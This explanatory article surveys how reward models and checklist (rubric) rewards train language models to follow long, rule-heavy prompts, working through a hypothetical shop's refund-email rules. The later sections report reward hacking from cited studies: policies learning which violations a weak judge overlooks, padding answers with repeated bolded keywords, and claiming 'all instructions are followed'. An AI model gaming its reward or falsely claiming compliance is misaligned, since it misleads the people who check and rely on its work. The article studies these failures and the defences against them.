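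### OpenGenAlign

When prompts are only moderately long, a strong model can judge them whole. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *OpenGenAlign*, built 33,000 preference pairs this way, divided equally among three tasks: answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data, and summarising news articles. Two of 12 language models, picked at random for each prompt, wrote the responses. OpenAI's o3 then compared them for invented facts, completeness, wordiness and, in the question-answering task, citation of sources. The researchers told o3 to give most weight to invented facts and completeness, and took the majority of three verdicts.

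To check the labels, three annotators who had studied journalism judged 100 pairs from each task. Their majority verdict matched o3's for 81% of pairs, from 77% for question answering to 83% for restaurant descriptions.

Existing reward models did worse on these tasks than on RewardBench. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, for example, scored 94.4% on RewardBench and 76.0% here. The best of the eight tested reached 78.1%, while a classifier the researchers trained on the new pairs reached 85.9%. Because o3 labelled both the training and test pairs, the 85.9% measures agreement with o3, not with people. It is higher than the 81% agreement between o3 and people, so the classifier has probably learned some preferences particular to o3.

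Zhang and colleagues then used the new classifier to train two Llama models with PPO, and compared it with the best existing reward model. The table shows how often o3 preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the starting model:

| Policy | Best existing reward model | Reward model trained on OpenGenAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.6% | 81.1% |

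These win rates have the same weakness, since o3 both labelled the data and judged the answers. A better test used HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. When the new reward model picked the best of four answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose from 38.3 to 46.4 on HotpotQA and from 14.6 to 24.9 on MuSiQue. Picking one at random would have left the scores about the same. The researchers don't report this test with the older reward model, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the new data.

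The "long" prompts are also only moderately long. The training limit was 4,096 tokens, so the shop's prompt would not fit. Each of the three tasks has much the same requirements every time, so a model trained on this data gets little practice with unfamiliar rules.

### Prompts with more requirements

Adding rules to a training prompt only helps if the correct response depends on them. *LearnLM*, Google's 2024 report on tuning Gemini for tutoring, found that vague system prompts were counterproductive in fine-tuning because the model learned to ignore instructions that didn't help it predict the reply. The team therefore gave each conversation its own system prompt, describing the teaching behaviour in that conversation. Human raters then judged how well responses followed these prompts, and Google trained a reward model on their ratings. According to the report, reinforcement learning with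 this reward model improved instruction following much more than fine-tuning did.

Programs can generate such prompts in far greater numbers. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, created 48,000 prompts by combining 23 types of requirement that a program can check. They varied the difficulty of the prompts, the quality gap between the two responses, and whether the responses began with the same text, as answers A and B do.

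Models trained on prompts of moderate difficulty generalised best across tasks. Pairs with a large gap in quality were generally more useful than close pairs, but a mixture of both often worked best. Shared openings gave small, consistent improvements. Kim and colleagues measured language models trained on such data, so their findings may not carry over to a separate reward model.

There is a simple reason why moderate difficulty might help. Suppose a model follows each requirement 90% of the time, independently, and writes eight responses to every prompt:

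| Requirements | Chance that a response meets them all | Chance that the eight include both a perfect and an imperfect response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 57% |
| 12 | 28% | 93% |
| 30 | 4% | 29% |

When a prompt has one requirement, all eight responses are often perfect, so there is nothing to compare, but when it has 30, usually none is perfect. A developer could still pair two imperfect responses, but the training data would rarely include an example that follows every rule. The number of requirements that counts as moderate therefore depends on the model and should rise as models improve.

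In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset whose prompts have 13.4 requirements on average, with 78.8% having ten or more. They started with about 30,000 prompts and responses from Tulu 3's instruction-following data. They used programs and language models to identify properties that each response already had, such as its length, keywords or tone, and turned these into requirements, so at least one response can satisfy them. Language models then rewrote the prompts to include the new requirements, wrote new responses, and voted for the best versions. The dataset cost about $175 to build.

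To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned two base models on the original data and on the new data. They tested them on the same tasks with 5, 10, 15 and all available requirements. The table gives the percentage of responses that met every requirement:

| Base model | Training data | 5 | 10 | 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | original | 19.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RECAST | 18.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
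| Qwen2.5 7B | original | 19.5 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RECAST | 14.5 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Training on the RECAST data helped both models at every level with ten or more requirements, but made both slightly worse at five. This is some of the best evidence that the number of requirements in training matters, because the two datasets share the same underlying tasks. But their responses came from different models, and the test prompts come from the RECAST data, which favours models trained on it. The scores move in steps of half a point, so each level probably has about 200 prompts, and a four-point difference is only about eight responses.

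The average score on two reasoning and knowledge tests was 1.6 points lower for Llama and 2.6 points lower for Qwen than after training on the original data, although Guo and colleagues say that general abilities did not suffer. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each requirement then raised both averages slightly above their levels after training on the original data.

The results in RECAST seem to favour harder prompts than Kim and colleagues' results do, but the two are compatible. In RECAST, Guo and colleagues gave their models finished responses to imitate, so the models didn't have to solve the hard prompts themselves. Preference pairs drawn from a model's own responses, however, are useful only if some of those responses are clearly better than others.

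### How much of the data should be long?

Adding long prompts doesn't have to reduce accuracy on short ones. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on 50,000 ordinary comparisons and another on the same comparisons plus their 33,000 new pairs. Accuracy rose from 85.4% to 86.1% on RewardBench and from 74.0% to 86.0% on the OpenGenAlign test. The second model had more data in total, and the added pairs came from the same tasks and labeller as the test, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain is due to length. It also doesn't show which proportion of the two kinds of data is best.

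Most experiments that vary the mix concern other stages of training. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (October 2026) extended a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's context to 128,000 tokens using three ratios of short to long text. At every ratio, choosing the long documents carefully rather than at random raised the score on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, by about four to five points. The paper says finding the best ratio would take a broader search.

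*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, describes a data mix for long-context training that improved results. The team behind JetBrains' coding model could not reproduce those gains, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). They also found that long reasoning traces made up most of their longest examples and pushed the model towards that style of writing, so they reduced their share. A dataset can contain plenty of long text but very little that resembles a company's rules.

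Adding more preference data did not always improve DPO, so the Olmo 3 team compared prompt mixes of a fixed size. Adding prompts from one subject area didn't reliably improve results in that area, since the benefit also depended on how much the two responses in each pair differed. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) studied five public datasets, and its selected mixture performed better than the Tulu 3 preference data despite being 30% smaller. The best composition depended on the task. Neither project isolated the effect of prompt length.

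Ratios of long to short data from pre-training can't be copied directly to reward models, because the two kinds of training weight examples differently. Pre-training averages its loss over tokens, so a long document counts for more than a short one. The Bradley-Terry loss gives each pair equal weight, however long the prompt is. In LongRM's second stage, about 93% of the examples were short comparisons. If each were 1,000 tokens long, they would have supplied only about 6% of the tokens.

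If a developer adopts a pre-training ratio of 66% short to 34% long, measured in tokens, and short prompts are 1,000 tokens long and long prompts are 100,000, only about one preference pair in 200 would have a long prompt.

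## Scoring each requirement separately

Even with long prompts in its training data, a reward model still has the hard task of processing thousands of tokens and combining everything it finds into one number. Checklist rewards, also called rubric rewards, divide this task into smaller ones. A model or a person lists the prompt's requirements once, a checker answers a short question about each, and the training program combines the answers into a score.

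### From a system prompt to a reward

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). First, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model turned each of 130,000 chatbot requests into a list of yes-or-no questions about its requirements, each with an importance weight from 0 to 100. Its input also included responses of varying quality from smaller models, so that it could list the ways a response might fail.

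For the homeware shop, the 12 rules become 12 questions. Most are the same for every customer, but the seventh depends on the case. For Ms Hale it should read "Does the email offer store credit instead of a card refund?" To write that question, the extractor has to find the clause about damaged sale items in the 6,000-token policy and compare it with the delivery date. The extractor still has to read the long prompt, but only once rather than for every response, so a developer can more easily use a stronger model or a person for this step.

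The next step is to check each requirement. A program can count the words and look for the order number and signature, but a judge model has to decide whether the email promises a date or offers the right remedy. In RLCF, the judge scored each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores. If a program could reliably check the item, they averaged its result with the judge's.

The weighted average of the item scores is the reward. RLCF uses it to choose the better of two responses, keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, and trains the policy with DPO. Many later projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several responses to the same prompt and the algorithm calculates for each

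advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

### How much one serious breach should cost

With equal weights, answer B loses only 1/12 of the score for the wrong remedy. Suppose another email, D, offers the right remedy but leaves out the order number and is signed "Customer Support". Four ways of combining the same verdicts give these scores:

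| Scoring | A: follows every rule | B: wrong remedy | D: two small slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Remedy has a weight of 5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Wrong remedy vetoes the whole score | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| All or nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under equal weights, B scores higher than D, even though D follows the shop's refund policy and B does not. If the three emails form a GRPO group, their average reward is 0.92, the same as B's, so B's advantage is zero and training does not discourage the wrong remedy. With the veto, B's advantage is −1.40 and D's is +0.51.

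Giving the remedy a larger weight corrects this example, but enough small errors can still outweigh a correct remedy. An email with the right remedy and six small slips would score 0.63, less than B's 0.69. Criteria with equal weights may also affect the score unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can separate good from bad responses more sharply on some criteria than on others. If the judge's average score drops from 0.95 to 0.05 for a wrong signature but only from 0.6 to 0.4 for a wrong remedy, the signature counts four and a half times as much.

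Vetoes avoid this kind of trade. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out banking tasks, uses

reward = G × (weight of the requirements met / total weight)

where G is 1 if the agent meets every mandatory requirement and 0 otherwise. If a program check tied to a requirement fails, the requirement fails too.

If a judge wrongly reports a violation 5% of the time, a single veto would give a zero to 5% of perfect emails, and 12 independent vetoes would give a zero to 46%. The shop would do better to reserve vetoes for a few serious rules. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a slightly more lenient rule, in which a response scores zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. A single partial failure therefore doesn't reduce the reward to zero.

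All-or-nothing scoring rewards a response only if it meets every requirement. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this reward with one based on the share of requirements met, using each to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The model met every requirement in 51.4% of test conversations before this training, 58.1% after training with the all-or-nothing reward, and 53.6% after training with the share-based reward. But the test counts only perfect responses, which favours the all-or-nothing reward.

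Some of the figures also look wrong. For a reward that averaged the two methods, the paper gives an overall score of 55.7%, but the three category scores average 52.8%. With the share as the reward, the model apparently got 11 points worse on complex single requests and 13 points better on conversations. The paper may have swapped those two numbers.

All-or-nothing scoring also fails when the list is too hard. If every response in a group breaks at least one rule, they all score zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

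### When a higher score means a worse answer

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) contains the best evidence on how to combine requirements. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions, using the same criteria with different ways of adding them up. They then measured coverage, the score on detailed criteria written for each question, and appropriateness, the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training had not used. A judge model assessed both:

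| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with changed weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on a weighted sum of the scores raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model wrote answers four times as long, and in one case the advice to call an ambulance came more than 2,000 characters in. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while changing the weights recovered none. No version came close to the untrained model on appropriateness, so combining the scores better fixes only part of the problem.

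The researchers attribute this to adding up the scores, which rewards an easy criterion as much as a hard one of equal weight. They checked this by editing the model's answers before any training. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A developer could easily run the same check on any checklist. If deleting the remedy from a good refund email barely changes the reward, the weights or the list need revising.

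The result doesn't hold for creative and other writing tasks, where a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. It also doesn't show that separate scoring is better, because a judge that read the whole list and gave one score did about as well as the best alternative. But Pan and colleagues found that judges check requirements more accurately one at a time. One way to reconcile these findings is to check each requirement separately and then combine the verdicts in groups.

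Groups can also reflect dependencies between rules. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises plain sums for treating a checklist as unordered. For example, an email that states the right currency for the wrong remedy hardly deserves credit for the currency.

### Checklists compared with ordinary reward models

The RLCF experiments trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on pairs labelled in different ways. The alternatives included two classifier reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM, and the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. FollowBench adds constraints to a request one at a time, and the first three columns give the percentage of its requests on which the policy satisfied every constraint. InFoBench measures the share of requirements met, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answers in general chat, adjusted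 for length.

| Source of the labels | One constraint | Three | Five | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 87.4 | 72.3 | 54.4 | 78.1 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 79.6 | 67.4 | 56.5 | 82.0 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 86.4 | 69.0 | 49.7 | 83.5 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 87.2 | 62.4 | 54.9 | 76.1 | 33.4 |
| Judge and programs with a checklist | 88.6 | 75.8 | 61.8 | 84.1 | 37.1 |

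The checklist raised the result by 1.2 points with one constraint and 7.4 points with five, which is consistent with it helping mainly on demanding prompts. Using the same judge without a checklist lowered several scores, so the improvement didn't come just from using a large model as the teacher. But Skywork's reward model was much better for general chat. Its results also don't fit a simple account of short-prompt bias, because it did the most harm on requests with one constraint and helped slightly on those with five.

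The checklist score was less accurate than Skywork's on RewardBench (80.7% compared with 89.9% on difficult chat), but training with it produced a model that followed instructions better. A company that needs its rules followed would therefore have made the wrong choice if it had picked between the two by RewardBench accuracy.

Checklists also work on conversations with system prompts. He et al. trained Maverick with checklists and raised its share of perfect responses from 42.4% to 51.5% on test conversations where it had to follow a system prompt. These conversations average 9.8 criteria and 11 turns, so they are much closer to the shop's situation than a single request is. But the study didn't compare checklists with an ordinary reward model, so it doesn't show which works better.

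No published study appears to compare checklist rewards with an ordinary reward model on prompts of thousands of tokens. RLCF used conversations of at most two turns and limited training sequences to 2,048 tokens. Its results support checklists for short prompts with several requirements. It is still unknown whether the advantage grows or shrinks when someone has to extract the checklist from a long document.

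### Rewards from programs

Checking a requirement with a program takes very little compute, and the result doesn't depend on how polished the response is. But programs can check only certain kinds of requirement, and a policy may learn to satisfy those without learning to follow instructions in general.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested this with IFBench, which has 58 new kinds of requirement. Peng and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated benchmark for judge models. Small models already scored above 80% on the older IFEval, which has 25 kinds of requirement, while leading models of early 2025 such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50% on Pyatkin and colleagues' test. They attribute the gap to overfitting, but they also chose the new requirements to be challenging, so the gap exaggerates the effect of overfitting.

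In a more convincing experiment, the researchers trained a model on numerical limits between 20 and 40, such as "at most 30 sentences", and tested it on limits between 1 and 20. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the same range as the test. A model trained on a wider range that included the test range did as well as that second model or better. So a policy may handle unseen values poorly, even for a kind of requirement it was trained on.

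Varying the training requirements helped in other ways too:

- Training with up to five or six requirements per prompt gave better results than training with up to three, although no IFEval prompt has more than three and no IFBench prompt more than two.
- A larger and more varied set of requirements improved generalisation. Adding more of IFEval's own kinds mostly helped on IFEval and made less difference on the new test.
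- Leaving out all training on length or keywords hurt IFEval results most. Leaving out upper and lower case or formatting hardly mattered.

Reinforcement learning on IFEval's kinds of requirement and 29 new ones raised an eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model's score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on the new test. Program-checked training can therefore help a model follow unfamiliar requirements. How much it helps may depend more on the data than on the algorithm. In a separate comparison on identical prompts, reinforcement learning beat DPO by ten points on IFEval but by only 1.3 on the new test.

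Many business rules can't be checked by a program. *VerIF* (2025) combined program checks with a judge model, then removed each in turn. Removing the programs lowered the trained model's IFEval score from 84.5% to 76.2%, and removing the judge lowered its score on CFBench, a broader test of constraints, from 72% to 59%. The shop would need both, since a program can count an email's words but can't tell whether "you'll have it before the weekend" promises a date.

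### Requirements missing from the list

A checker can't apply a requirement that is missing from its list, so sampling more verdicts doesn't help. He et al. trained a model to write checklists, and its F1 score against lists by human experts rose from 0.64 to 0.79. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) identifies missing constraints, irrelevant criteria and several demands merged into one item as common faults. Most of its generated lists have five to eight items, fewer than the shop would need.

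Showing the extractor some candidate responses may help. The RLCF paper reports a manual assessment of lists for 50 requests, in which lists made this way scored 82 for comprehensiveness, compared with 74 for lists made from the request alone. GPT-4o assessed lists for 500 requests and rated the request-only lists as more comprehensive. Still, the policy trained on lists made with candidate responses satisfied every constraint on FollowBench 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the policy trained on request-only lists.

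*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty lists before training begins. A company can check its standing rules more simply. The shop uses one system prompt for every customer, so an employee can check 12 questions once. The remaining weak point is the seventh, which depends on each customer's case. If the extractor misses the 14-day condition there, the checklist will consistently reward card refunds.

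### Judges that overlook violations

Judge models detect violations less reliably than they recognise requirements that a response meets, and training can make this worse because the policy learns which mistakes go unnoticed. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. They counted how many of these a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected:

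| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off, so a developer watching only the reward would have kept training.

A better judge gives less false credit, but it costs more and still makes some errors. He and colleagues instead trained their own judge on human verdicts, which raised its F1 score from 0.52 to 0.73, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. False credit also depends on how the criteria are worded. In about a third of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, a criterion contained two requirements and the judge accepted a response that met only one. The shop's second rule, to use the customer's title and surname,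 is therefore safer as two questions, one about the title and one about the surname.

Anyone reporting results should also name the judge. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu and colleagues found that changing the judge shifted a model's score by five to nine points but hardly changed the ranking of models. They recommend using programs to check format requirements.

### Following the list but not its purpose

A policy can also satisfy every item as written and still give a bad answer. Pyatkin and colleagues show an extreme case in which the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and required certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The policy wrote nothing about the flower shop and printed the keywords in bold over and over. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) warns that tests that check only the constraints would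 count such a response as good instruction following.

Even with an accurate judge, training on checklists can produce answers that score better on the list but are worse overall. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a panel compared the original model with one trained using the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklists, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. In the checklists, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The researchers consider this imbalance a plausible but unproven cause. The shop's list is less lopsided because it has a word limit and several prohibitions.

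The usual remedy is to add items that describe the purpose. In early RLCF runs, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the researchers gave every list an extra item, with the maximum weight, that required a direct response in a suitable tone without unnecessary information. He et al. noticed responses that ended with claims such as "all instructions are followed", and added a criterion against this kind of self-praise. *CARE* (2026) treats criteria against gaming as vetoes, so credit on other criteria can't make up for a violation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out random criteria during training, which makes it harder for a policy to tailor its answers to a fixed list.

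Pyatkin and colleagues brought back an ordinary reward model to judge the qualities that their programs couldn't. If V is the reward from the programs and is above zero, the policy receives

V + 1 if the reward model's score is above a threshold, or V − 0.5 if it is not

The combined reward largely restored general chat quality. The program-only reward had lowered the AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3, and the combined reward brought it back to 31.6. But the combined reward also lost more of the gain in instruction following than the paper suggests. On the researchers' own IFBench, the model scored 25.5% before training, 44.6% with programs alone, and only 30% with the combined reward.

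It could also bring back short-prompt bias. Suppose each of the shop's rules is worth one point, so answer A has a V of 12 and answer B has 11. The faulty reward model from earlier scores A at 1.0 and B at 2.0. With a threshold of 1.5, A receives 11.5 and B receives 12, and the policy learns to offer the wrong remedy again. The difference between the bonus and the penalty should therefore be smaller than the value of any rule the shop cares about.

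### The cost of many checks

Grading two responses to each of RLCF's 130,000 requests took about 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, while training the policy took about three hours. With five scores per item instead of 25, grading took 40 hours. The resulting models did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench but improved less consistently on FollowBench.

Long prompts could multiply the compute this takes. If a judge rereads the shop's 6,000-token policy for each of 12 questions, it reads at least 72,000 tokens per email, or 576,000 for a group of eight. Asking all the questions in one call uses fewer tokens but is less accurate. A better way to reduce the reading is to put the relevant facts into the questions. If the seventh question mentions store credit, the judge can answer it from the email alone, and most of the other questions need only the email and a few details from the conversation.

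Writing the lists is relatively cheap. *CM2* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools over several turns, derives its checklists from existing records at about $0.10 each. At that price, 40,000 lists would cost $4,000, far less than paying people to read 40,000 long prompts. The developer would still pay for judging every response during training.
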